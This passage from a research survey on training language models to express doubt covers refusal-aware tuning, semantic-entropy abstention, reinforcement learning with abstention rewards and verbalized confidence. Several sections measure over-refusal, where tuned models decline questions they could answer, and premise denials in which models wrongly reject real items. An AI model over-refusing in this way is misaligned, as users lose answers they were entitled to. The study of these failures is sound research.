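A model that doesn't express doubt in words might still reveal it by writing more than it needs to. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation. They gave 14 models questions with reference answers of at most three tokens and told them to be as concise as possible. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose, and GPT-4o was verbose 29% of the time.

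Some verbose replies repeated the question or added unrequested detail. Others were vague or listed several candidates. One model, asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, generated "It is very large." Another, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, but the correct answer was bunny costumes.

Verbose replies contained, on average, 12 percentage points fewer of the reference answer's words than concise ones, although this measure if anything favours longer replies. Uncertainty also rose with length in the four models tested for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when no informative first word stands out, the model begins with a safe word, such as the first word of a restated question, and then has to continue the sentence.

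Even in this setting, a reply's length is only weak evidence that it is wrong. On one set of questions about long documents, GPT-4o's concise replies contained 63% of the reference words and its verbose replies contained 52%, which means many concise replies were wrong too. Verbose replies were better in 7 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. Claude 3 Haiku's were better by 9 points on questions that required combining several documents.

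Length as a sign of doubt also depends on an instruction to be brief. Without one, length mostly reflects the request and the training data. A model trained on long answers writes at length whether or not it is sure, and the short-answer training that Hu and colleagues studied made replies more uniform in length. After either kind of training, a reader has little reason to take a long reply as a sign of doubt.

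## Training models to say "I don't know"

Developers can train a model to express doubt more directly by putting "I don't know" in the training answers, as Kang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues did for unfamiliar questions. Choosing which questions get that answer is difficult. If developers choose poorly, the model refuses questions it could have answered and keeps making up answers to others.

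### Refusal-aware tuning

The usual recipe, refusal-aware tuning, has four steps.

1. Ask the model every question in the training set.
2. Compare its replies with the reference answers.
3. Keep the answers to the questions it got right. For the rest, replace the answer with "I don't know", or keep the answer and add a mark of doubt.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the result.

R-Tuning, a 2024 method that judges the model on one reply per question, is the standard baseline. Zhu, Ma and colleagues applied their version of it to Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2025). They trained one copy on MMLU and another on TriviaQA, then also tested the TriviaQA copy on Natural Questions (NQ), which was not in its training data. The table gives the percentages of questions answered correctly and incorrectly; the model declined the rest. CRaFT, explained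 below, is their own method.

| Version | MMLU: right / wrong | TriviaQA: right / wrong | NQ: right / wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 66.8 / 33.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
| Original, with a prompt allowing "I don't know" | 50.0 / 17.0 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
| R-Tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 17.2 / 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

On TriviaQA, R-Tuning reduced wrong answers by 20 percentage points and right answers by 21. Accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose from 67% to 77%, so its refusals were somewhat selective. On NQ, the model declined 57% of the questions and answered 40% of the rest correctly, the same accuracy as before training, so refusing at random would have worked as well.

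Zhu and colleagues score models with a formula that makes this comparison:

score = right after − wrong after × (right before / wrong before)

For R-Tuning on NQ, the score is 17.2 − 25.6 × (40.3/59.7) = −0.1. The term after the minus sign is the share of questions the original model would still answer correctly if it declined questions at random until it made as few errors as the trained model. On TriviaQA, R-Tuning scored 18.8. The prompt alone scored 5.0 on NQ, better than either kind of training.

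### Why models refuse questions they could answer

Over-refusal accounts for some of the drop in correct answers on TriviaQA, but probably not all of it, because ordinary fine-tuning with no "I don't know" targets also lowered the share of correct answers, from 66.8% to 55.0%.

Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. One occurs when similar questions get opposite labels. For example, a model may correctly name the city Chicago O'Hare airport is in but get the city wrong for Chicago Rockford airport. Training then teaches it to answer the first question and refuse the second, although its internal representations of the two are nearly identical. In the data for Llama 3 on MMLU, the representations of answered and refused questions overlapped heavily. A model that cannot tell such questions apart will reproduce their mix of labels and refuse some that it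 could answer.

The other conflict arises because the model changes during training while its labels stay fixed. A question about how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United" might get the label "I don't know" because the original model answered 1. If the model comes to favour the right answer, 3, during training, training on that label would teach it to hide something it knows. To see how common this is, the researchers fine-tuned a trial copy on only the questions the model answered best. Among the MMLU questions where the model had initially given the right letter a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%, though some of the rises may have been small.

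The proportions of the data can add to the problem. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" targets for every kept answer. Suppose a model can answer 800 of 1,200 training questions. To reach that ratio, a developer might combine the 400 it can't answer with only 100 of the 800 it can. Suppose also that the 1,200 include a group of 100 similar questions, and the model can answer 80 of them. All 20 that it can't answer enter the training data, but only about 10 of the other 80 do, so about two-thirds of the group's targets are "I don't know". If the model can't tell these questions apart, it will refuse them all under greedy decoding, including the 80 it could have answered.

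CRaFT addresses the two conflicts by discarding data. It drops the questions that the model first answered wrongly but improved on in the trial run. From the rest, it keeps the right answers the model was most certain of, and replaces the wrong answers it was least certain of with "I don't know". This leaves out the questions the model gets wrong with confidence, so the model is not trained to refuse them.

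CRaFT gave fewer right answers than R-Tuning in seven of the eight combinations of model and test that Zhu and colleagues report, although they present it as a cure for over-refusal. But it also makes fewer errors. On MMLU, Llama 3 declined 37% of the questions after CRaFT and got 85% of the rest right. After R-Tuning, it declined 14% and got 75% of the rest right.

The survey by Wen and colleagues describes experiments in which full fine-tuning on refusals caused over-refusal and forgetting, while LoRA reduced both and still improved abstention. Two groups reduced mistaken refusals by running DPO after refusal tuning, with preference pairs that favoured answering known questions and refusing unknown ones.

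### Choosing by agreement instead of correctness

A single reply is a noisy test of whether a model knows an answer. If a model assigns 40% probability to 1903, the correct year of the first Tour de France, then whether one sampled reply is right, and so whether the question gets "I don't know" as its training answer, largely depends on chance.

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, base the choice on how much the model's replies disagree. They sample ten replies, group them by meaning and compute

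semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of replies in each group. Ten replies that split 4, 3, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 1.28, while a split of 9 and 1 gives 0.33. With a threshold of 1, the evenly split question would get "I don't know" and the other would keep the model's own answer.

The method works without reference answers. It also fits this report's definition of honesty better than a target based on correctness would, because its target depends on the model's own signal, even when that signal is wrong.

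They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to answer either in a few words or in one full sentence. Their score measures the distance from a model that answers everything correctly. If C is the share of all questions answered correctly and I the share answered incorrectly, it is

√((I² + (1 − C)²) / 2)

Lower is better. A model that answers everything and is right 70% of the time scores 0.30, and one that refuses everything scores 0.71.

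| Rule for assigning "I don't know" | Short answers, same dataset | Short answers, other datasets | Sentences, same dataset | Sentences, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.467 | 0.525 | 0.380 | 0.425 |
| Wrong answer (R-Tuning) | 0.469 | 0.508 | 0.399 | 0.438 |
| Entropy of exact wordings | 0.438 | 0.485 | 0.521 | 0.541 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.428 | 0.473 | 0.364 | 0.406 |

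The exact-wording rule works much better with short answers than with sentences. Short answers that differ in wording usually differ in meaning, so the rule does nearly as well as semantic entropy. With sentences, a model that answers Paris every time can still word it ten different ways. The rule then assigns "I don't know" to questions the model can answer, and the result is worse than no training. Semantic entropy was best in all four settings, though its gain over the untrained model on sentences was small. Tjandra and colleagues also chose the best of nine thresholds for each entropy rule, while R-Tuning has no threshold to adjust.

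### Marking doubt after the answer

A model may know an answer only partly, so *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) weights each training question by how often the model answers it correctly. Its method, knowledge-weighted tuning, samples five replies to each question. If k of them are right, the question gets a weight of (k + 1)/6 in the loss, which ranges from 1/6 when none are right to 1 when all five are. When none are right, the training target is still the true answer, followed by a special marker that means "I don't know".

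The next table compares this method with R-Tuning on Llama 3.2 3B. Both methods use the marker. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Method | Right answers marked as doubtful | Wrong answers marked as doubtful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval (general questions) | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% |
| | Knowledge-weighted | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA (medical exam) | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% |
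| | Knowledge-weighted | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% |
| | Knowledge-weighted | 4% | 22% |

With knowledge-weighted tuning, the model marked far fewer right answers as doubtful, which is the improvement the paper emphasises, but it also left many more errors unmarked. The trade-off was favourable on MedQA, where the gap between the two columns widened from about 14 points to 29. On SciQ the gap narrowed, so the model had mainly become less likely to express doubt. When every question was weighted equally, the share of right MedQA answers marked as doubtful rose from 22% to 42%.

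Placing the marker after the answer worked better than placing it before the answer or using it alone. With the marker at the end, the model can take the whole answer into account instead of having to signal doubt before producing one. A developer can also suppress the marker and use the model as an ordinary one.

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to individual tokens. Their method, SEAL, adds a reject token to the vocabulary. Whenever the model's top choice differs from the target, the reject token receives part of the target probability:

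reject share = 0.5 × (1 − p(target) / p(top choice))

If the model gives 10% to the target, "1903", and 40% to its top choice, "1904", the reject share is 0.5 × (1 − 0.10/0.40) = 0.375. Training then pushes the model towards 62.5% on "1903" and 37.5% on the reject token, instead of 100% on "1903". An extra penalty discourages the reject token when the model's top choice is right.

In a test of 500 questions about facts such as the occupations of obscure people, the model gave the reject token a probability below 10% on three-quarters of the known questions and ranked it among the three most likely tokens on 78% of the unknown ones. When the reject token was used to trigger refusals, the model trained with SEAL answered more known questions correctly and refused more unknown ones than the model trained with R-Tuning.

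SEAL works token by token, so it can also be used on long answers. For these, Huang and colleagues used the reject token to steer the model away from uncertain wording. In biographies by Llama 3 8B, 25.0% of claims were true after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.8% with SEAL, still below the base model's 33.1%.

### Questions about things that do not exist

All the rules above require testing the model first, and the resulting labels suit only that model. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) avoid this by inventing terms that no model should know. They checked 676 such terms against three search engines and a large pretraining corpus, then wrote questions that pair an invented term with a real one. The model is trained to explain the real term and acknowledge that the other does not exist.

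The test of HypoTermInstruct used 400 pairs of training runs, with 100 random settings for each of four models. Both runs in a pair used the same settings and about 69,000 examples, but in one, HypoTermInstruct replaced 13% of the ordinary instruction data.

On new questions with invented terms, the median gain was about 25 percentage points for the two versions of Gemma 3 4B, but only 0.2 and 1.2 points for the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Explicit refusals on real terms rose by at most 1.8 points, and the models ignored those terms less often, so over-refusal was mild. There was little benefit beyond invented terms, as the share of true facts in biographies rose by less than one point in every model. Gemma seems to have learned mostly to recognise the kind of question in the dataset.

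### Abstaining on new subjects

Researchers disagree about whether abstention training teaches a general skill. According to Wen and colleagues, the R-Tuning paper argues that refusal does not depend on the task, but Feng and colleagues found that it transferred poorly across subjects and models. The NQ results above, where R-Tuning did no better than random refusal, support the sceptical view, but Tjandra and colleagues found modest gains on other datasets.

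*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) provides a harder test based on the video game Minecraft. It has 700 questions that the game's wiki could answer as of 31 March 2025, and 300 about features added to the wiki only later. One of the later questions asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the older wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and therefore provides 0 points.

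Thakur and colleagues count Qwen's reply as a failure too. They call it a premise denial, because the model rejects something it cannot check. They count only a reply that acknowledges missing information as a correct abstention. The answers in HypoTermInstruct state that unfamiliar terms do not exist, so by this standard they could teach a bad habit. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel tested invented terms and real ones, but they report no separate results for real terms that were new to the model, so their results cannot show whether it learned to deny that such terms exist.

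Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, models abstained on 17% of the unanswerable questions without documents and on 56% with five related passages from the older wiki. With the passages, neither larger nor newer models abstained more reliably. Without documents, Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model, answering 54% of the answerable questions correctly, but it abstained on under 4% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5 mini answered fewer correctly (38%) but abstained on 43% of the unanswerable ones.

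Reasoning made models abstain less often when they had no documents, as it had in AbstentionBench. Among 13 models with a reasoning mode, turning it on lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average. In more than half of the cases where a model no longer correctly abstained, it denied the question's premise instead.

Thakur and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. All three abstained correctly more often than their base models but attempted fewer answerable questions. They had become more cautious without becoming much better at recognising what they could answer. Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original Qwen 2.5 3B, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Missing documents cannot explain most of those refusals, because the search returned the relevant passage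 for 91% of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger general-purpose model, correctly abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones.

### Rewarding abstention

Refusal-aware tuning sets each label before training starts. Reinforcement learning can avoid this, because it scores the replies the model currently gives. In the simplest version, a right answer gets a reward of 1, an abstention gets c and a wrong answer gets 0, with c between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right gets p on average, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is greater than c. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule on a different scale, because subtracting c from every reward and dividing by 1 − c gives their rewards for a confidence threshold of c.

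The rule gives the right incentive, but a model may not learn from it. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that ordinary policy-gradient methods, which make well-rewarded replies more likely, can produce a model that always abstains. They trained a small network to solve mazes in which it could either reach the goal or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. With a reward of 0.3 or more for retreating, the network soon always retreated. With 0.1, it stopped retreating altogether. With 0.2, it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving.

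Early in training, a model fails at most of what it attempts, so abstaining pays better. The more it abstains, the fewer successes it has to learn from. A simple model of this process has three adjustable scores that set the probabilities of success, abstention and error. The gradient on the success score is then

(probability of success) × (1 − average reward)

Suppose the model abstains 98% of the time, succeeds 1% and fails 1%, with c = 0.4. The average reward is 0.402 and the gradient is 0.01 × 0.598 ≈ 0.006. Training would therefore barely increase how often the model tries to answer, even though the reward for a success is more than twice the reward for abstaining.

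Arora and colleagues replace the average reward with a different objective, which they call GracefulRL:

(1 − c) × ln(probability of success) + c × ln(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm changes steeply when the probability is small, so training still pushes the model strongly away from giving up. In the same example, the gradient on the success score is 0.594, about a hundred times larger.

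The new objective does not reproduce the original rule exactly. If a model has a fixed probability p of solving a problem and can only choose how often to try, then under the original rewards it should never try when p is below c. In that case, the GracefulRL objective is highest when the model tries a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time, which gives an overall error rate of 1 − c. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.3, it would try 29% of the time and be wrong 20% of the time overall. A model that can tell from its own reasoning whether an attempt is going well could make fewer errors than this.

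### Results on mathematics and beyond

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B Base on mathematics problems with five values of c at once. Each problem ended with an instruction that indicated the value, from "very optimistic" for c = 0 to "quite careful and avoid guessing" for c = 0.8. On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the most cautious instruction reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

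If the optimistic version answered every problem, these figures imply that it got 21% right, and that the cautious version got 18% right, got 9% wrong and abstained on 73%. The cautious version would then be right on about two-thirds of the problems it answered. That is much better than 21%, but below the 80% that the original reward would require, as expected from the analysis of the objective.

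The GracefulRL model's final answers also reflected the doubt in its reasoning, which is often not the case after training on filtered traces. When it ran into difficulty, it wrote that it was not confident of solving the problem and then answered "I don't know". A comparison model rewarded only for right answers wrote that it would guess, and then gave the guess as its answer.

This caution carried over to subjects outside mathematics. On AbstentionBench, the average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.59 for the released Qwen3 4B Instruct. Indiscriminate refusal can also raise F1, so this is weaker evidence of good judgement than the AIME result.

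In one setting, rewarding caution also led to more successes. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, counting a game as an abstention if the model hit no mine but left the board unfinished. With c = 0.5, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Ordinary policy gradients with the same rewards again produced a model that never won. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely keeps the model in positions where it can still win.

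The choice of c depends on how serious an error would be, and a user can choose among the trained settings by changing the instruction in the prompt, without retraining the model. The user still sees only whether the model answered or abstained, not how confident it was.

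## Writing confidence into the training answers

A training answer that states a confidence, as a number or a hedge, can convey more than an abstention. The usual method is to sample the model several times on each training question, compute a confidence value from how often the samples agree or are correct, write that value into the target answer, and fine-tune the model on these answers.

### From ten samples to a target

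Suppose a model answers the question about the first Tour de France ten times, giving 1903 four times, 1904 three times, 1901 twice and 1907 once. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* turns each of these replies into a training target. For each reply, its method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), calculates the share of the other nine that agree, then looks up a hedge that people associate with that probability.

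| Sampled answer | Replies | Agreement with the other nine | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1903 | 4 | 3/9, or 33% | It is somewhat doubtful that the first Tour took place in 1903. |
| 1904 | 3 | 2/9, or 22% | It is unlikely that the first Tour took place in 1904. |
| 1901 | 2 | 1/9, or 11% | It is almost impossible that the first Tour took place in 1901. |
| 1907 | 1 | 0/9, or 0% | It is impossible that the first Tour took place in 1907. |

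The ten targets contain the years in their original proportions, so training should change only the wording of the model's answers and not its distribution over them. The method doesn't require correct answers.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, also start from ten samples but write one target per question, using the most common answer. Here that is 1903, which four of the ten samples gave. They then look up how often the most common answer is right across all the questions with that level of agreement. If it is right on 20% of them, the confidence value is 0.20. They add random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, so the target might read: "The answer is 1903 and my confidence score is 0.22."

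The lookup can change the value a lot. In one example from a hard multiple-choice exam, 8/10 agreement corresponds to only 35% accuracy. The researchers tested the lookup's effect by training a second version of GPT-4.1 mini on raw agreement.

| Test | ECE, raw agreement | ECE, after the lookup | AUROC, raw agreement | AUROC, after the lookup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
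| GSM8K | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Both versions ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, but the one trained on raw agreement was overconfident, because the model's samples agree with each other more often than they are right. Raw agreement teaches the model to describe its own distribution accurately, even when that distribution is overconfident, while the lookup teaches it to state how often such answers are right. The lookup is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

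In both methods, the target contains the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. Training therefore adds no new facts, which avoids the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found. Accuracy barely changed in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues. The noise made no measurable difference to calibration, but it did make the confidence values more fine-grained. On TriviaQA, the model used 81 distinct values with noise and 12 without it.

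### Woven in, appended or given as a number

FUT has two written formats. One puts the hedge within the sentence, as in the table above, and the other adds a phrase such as "It is unlikely" after the unchanged reply. A numerical version, included for comparison, uses an added output layer to predict the confidence as a number from the model's activations. This version doesn't write the number as text, so it shows what confidence the model can learn to signal, which may differ from what it can learn to state in its replies.

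The table gives results for Olmo 2 13B, trained on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things. Faithfulness is averaged equally over levels of confidence, so a model that never hedges scores 0.5. A score of 1 means that wording and agreement match perfectly.

| Version | Faithfulness: PopQA / NQ / TriviaQA | Accuracy: PopQA / NQ / TriviaQA | PopQA replies less faithful than before | PopQA replies below 0.5 |
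| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.52 / 0.53 / 0.53 | 23.6% / 44.7% / 66.1% | – | – |
| Original, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 / 0.60 / 0.59 | 24.9% / 48.0% / 69.2% | – | – |
| Woven in | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.77 | 21.9% / 41.4% / 65.7% | 10% | 5% |
| Appended | 0.73 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 23.1% / 41.1% / 64.9% | 8% | 21% |
| Number | 0.81 / 0.78 / 0.78 | – | 13% | 1% |

Woven hedges were more faithful than appended ones in all three models tested. In Tülu 3 8B, woven hedges scored 0.71 and appended ones 0.59, which was no better than asking the original model to express uncertainty. This is a little surprising, because a woven hedge usually comes before the answer, and knowledge-weighted tuning worked better with its marker of doubt at the end. The researchers suggest that woven hedges are easier to learn because they read more naturally.

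The formats also fail in different cases. Woven hedges and numbers lost the most faithfulness on questions where the original model was confident, because a plain answer was already faithful there and any added doubt made it less so. The numerical version never gave a confidence above 80% on PopQA. Most of the least faithful appended hedges expressed very low confidence, with 72% using "impossible" or "almost impossible".

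Those two phrases, which appeared in 54% of the woven replies on PopQA, are also a problem for readers. "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" reads as a denial, although the model produced it as its answer. The accuracy measure only checks whether the correct name appears somewhere in the reply, so the reply counts as right even when the hedge means the answer is impossible. A different set of hedges, running from "highly improbable" to "definite", was about as faithful (0.80), so developers have some freedom to choose better phrases. For answers with very little support, abstaining may be clearer.

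### What carries over to other tasks and subjects

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks, stating confidence in an answer and picking which of two questions the model is more likely to answer correctly. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. On new questions from the same sources, training to state confidence raised GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC by 0.17 on average. ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.75 to 0.04, but the starting figure overstates the usual calibration error. The researchers had removed many of the questions on which all ten samples agreed, which left a harder set.

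The next table shows GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence on three tests outside the training data: common misconceptions, medical cases and legal reasoning.

| Test | Measure | Before | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| | ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
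| | ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| | ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The benefit of training to state confidence carried over to new subjects, but the average gain in AUROC shrank to 0.05, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse. This training did not make a model better at comparing questions, nor did training on comparisons improve stated confidence, even in its ranking of right and wrong answers. Training on both tasks gave the best AUROC on all three tests, but the combined model apparently had more than twice as many training examples, which may explain part of its advantage. With Llama, combined training helped stated confidence but made comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

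In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that training on about a thousand graded answers was enough to beat confidence methods based on prompting and sampling. They gave models a question with a proposed answer and trained them to choose between two tokens that stood for "yes, it is correct" and "no". The probability of "yes" is the model's confidence. Each example only has to be graded right or wrong, because cross-entropy is a proper loss.

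They also compared this with a classifier trained on the activations of an unchanged model. The classifier did well enough on multiple-choice questions, but open-ended answers required updating the model with LoRA. Penalizing the updated model for moving away from the original model's predictions cut ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, averaged over six models, and left AUROC nearly the same. Unlike confidence written into the answer, this confidence stays in the token probabilities, so a user sees it only if the developer displays it.

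### Several confidences in one answer

Long answers need a confidence for each claim. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote these confidences into the text itself, whereas the appended lists that Wu and colleagues studied only name the uncertain claims. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs on a topic from Llama 2 7B and had a stronger model merge them into one, with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared. In their example, 90% of the samples name Alt-J as the band that sang "No Distance Left to Run" and 5% name Blur. The merged paragraph gives those percentages and becomes a target for fine-tuning.

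The song is by Blur, so this target matches the model's confidence but is badly wrong. A second stage, reinforcement learning, addresses that. Another model reads the paragraph and assigns probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right one. If this reader assigns 5% to Blur, the reward is ln 0.05 = −3.0, and if it assigns 50%, the reward is −0.7. This is a proper scoring rule applied to the reader's beliefs. Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if people who rely on its text make calibrated predictions.

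Reinforcement learning improved both calibration and accuracy compared with the first stage. The resulting model was much better calibrated than one rewarded only for stating correct answers, and at least as accurate, for both human and simulated readers. The improvement carried over from trivia to science and biomedical questions, and to biographies, which were not in the training data.

One of those biographies, of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, contains the sentence "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland." Byrne was born in South Africa. The hedge gives readers a reason not to rely on either country, but it also implies that one of them is correct.

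### Confidence after reasoning

A reasoning model can state its confidence after working through a problem. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* trains only this statement of confidence. For each grade-school mathematics problem, the method samples ten solutions and uses the percentage that are correct as the label, so four correct solutions give a confidence of 40. The model then writes its reasoning and answer freely, and the loss covers only the tokens of the confidence score.

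In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, this training raised the AUROC of stated confidence on GSM8K from 0.51 to 0.81 and cut ECE from 0.21 to 0.06. About 20% of replies contained self-checks such as "let me double-check", up from under 1.5%, and replies were longest where stated confidence was lowest. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% on GSM8K and from 41.2% to 56.6% on the harder MATH-500. The second model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, gained much less on MATH-500, and its AUROC there hardly moved.

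No training example demonstrated self-checking. The reasoning could still change because the model uses the same LoRA weights to write its reasoning and its score, and the loss did not constrain the reasoning. It is unclear why the reasoning changed in a useful direction. The position of the score mattered, since training lowered the model's accuracy when it had to state its confidence before reasoning.

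The more common approach is to train on the whole trace, but then the score is a tiny part of the target. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem. In the traces sampled from Ministral 3 8B, the median length was 399 tokens when the model was probably right and 2,064 when it was probably wrong. If the score takes two tokens and the loss is averaged over the trace, the score accounts for about 0.5% of the tokens in the loss at the shorter length and 0.1% at the longer.

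| Trace length | Score's share of the loss weights | Share if score tokens count three times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 399 tokens | 0.50% | 1.49% |
| 2,064 tokens | 0.10% | 0.29% |

Low scores, which matter most for correcting overconfidence, would therefore get the weakest training signal. Xi and colleagues gave the score tokens a weight of three when training Qwen3 14B. On three sets of factual questions outside the training data, this lowered ECE from 0.129 to 0.113 and raised AUROC from 0.768 to 0.783. The extra weight helped, but dilution was not the main obstacle, since training without the extra weight still cut ECE from the original model's 0.542 to 0.129. Ministral needed no extra weight because it writes its score twice.

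The larger gain came from the labels. Xi and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's answer will be right from its activations just before it answers. They replaced the confidence stated in each trace with the probe's score. In one trace, the model was asked for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and reasoned that it was York, with a confidence of "around 85%". The right answer is Glasgow. The probe gave 66%, so they changed 85 to 66 both in the reasoning and after the answer, and left York in place. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3 14B on 10,000 such traces, and trained other copies with different labels.

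| Confidence written into the traces | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's original number | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Accuracy of samples | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe's score for the trace | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Accuracy over 20 samples was a better estimate than the probe's score of how often the model would answer a question correctly, but it was a worse training label. Xi and colleagues think this is because the probe uses only information in the activations, which the trained model can also learn to read. Accuracy also varies in ways that the activations do not reflect, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question. The trained models reproduced probe labels on their training questions more closely than accuracy labels, which supports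 this explanation. However, obtaining probe labels requires access to the model's activations.

Changing the number in both the reasoning and the final score also kept the two consistent. When Xi and colleagues trained Qwen with ConfTuner, an existing method that adjusts only the final score, 28% of the replies that mentioned a confidence during the reasoning ended with a score more than 20 points away from it. One reply gave "maybe around 60%" in its reasoning and then a final score of 20. With probe labels, the share was 0.1%. Supervising only the score removes the dilution, but the score can then disagree with the reasoning before it.

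### A report or a manner of speaking

A sceptic could say that these models learn only a style. Training answers full of "unlikely" and "0.35" might teach a model to sound less certain in general, or to hedge on questions that look hard, without teaching it to report its own state.

Shuffling the labels tests the first possibility, because shuffled labels teach the same format without the information. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* includes a control trained on random confidence labels. Its ECE was about 0.11, compared with about 0.06 with correct labels and 0.21 for the original model, so random labels produced roughly two-thirds of the improvement. An overconfident model becomes better calibrated on average when it gives lower numbers, whatever they are based on. A fall in ECE is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. AUROC would be better evidence, but the study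 does not report it for this control. Replies grew by about 62 tokens with correct labels and about 13 with random ones, so most of the extra length depended on correct labels.

The experiments by Xi and colleagues are stronger evidence that the training changes more than style. Fine-tuning on traces with their original numbers left ECE almost as bad as before, so practice with the format alone was not enough to improve calibration much. The models' stated confidence also depended on which labels they were trained on. On the quarter of trivia questions where the original model's stated confidence most exceeded the probe's, the model trained on probe labels was within 16 points of the probe on average, while the model trained on the original numbers was 59 points away.

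Testing on new domains shows whether the model has learned only which training topics are hard. In most of these studies, ranking also improved on unfamiliar subjects, though by less than on familiar ones, which suggests that the model learned more than that. But the failure to transfer between tasks is evidence against the idea that training gave the model general access to its own confidence. If it had, a model that learned to state its confidence should also have become better at comparing two questions.

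The most direct check on hedges woven into answers is whether they agree with the model's own samples, and they did on two datasets outside the training data. The hedges also varied between answers to the same question, which they wouldn't have done if the model hedged only according to how hard the question looked. When the trained model was asked who directed *Anything Else*, its samples called Woody Allen "certain", "very likely" or "quite likely", and a different answer "almost impossible".

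Even so, a model can predict its own samples without examining its internal state. Kapoor and colleagues found that capable models can learn to judge whether other models' answers are right without access to those models' internals. Some of what looks like self-report may therefore be general knowledge about which questions are hard and which answers are plausible. A better test would take two models that know different things, train each on its own labels and on the other's, and see whether each predicts itself better.

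A model that reported its confidence faithfully would still be confident in some wrong answers. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. On questions where it chose the same wrong option nearly every time, the original model's confidence averaged 89%. The trained versions still averaged between 65% and 70%, whether their labels came from the probe or from the accuracy of sampled answers.

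## Reward models: the preference for length and the penalty on hedging

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to write hedged answers such as "I think it was 1903", but later preference training will remove the hedges if the reward model gives hedged replies low scores.

### From judgements to scores

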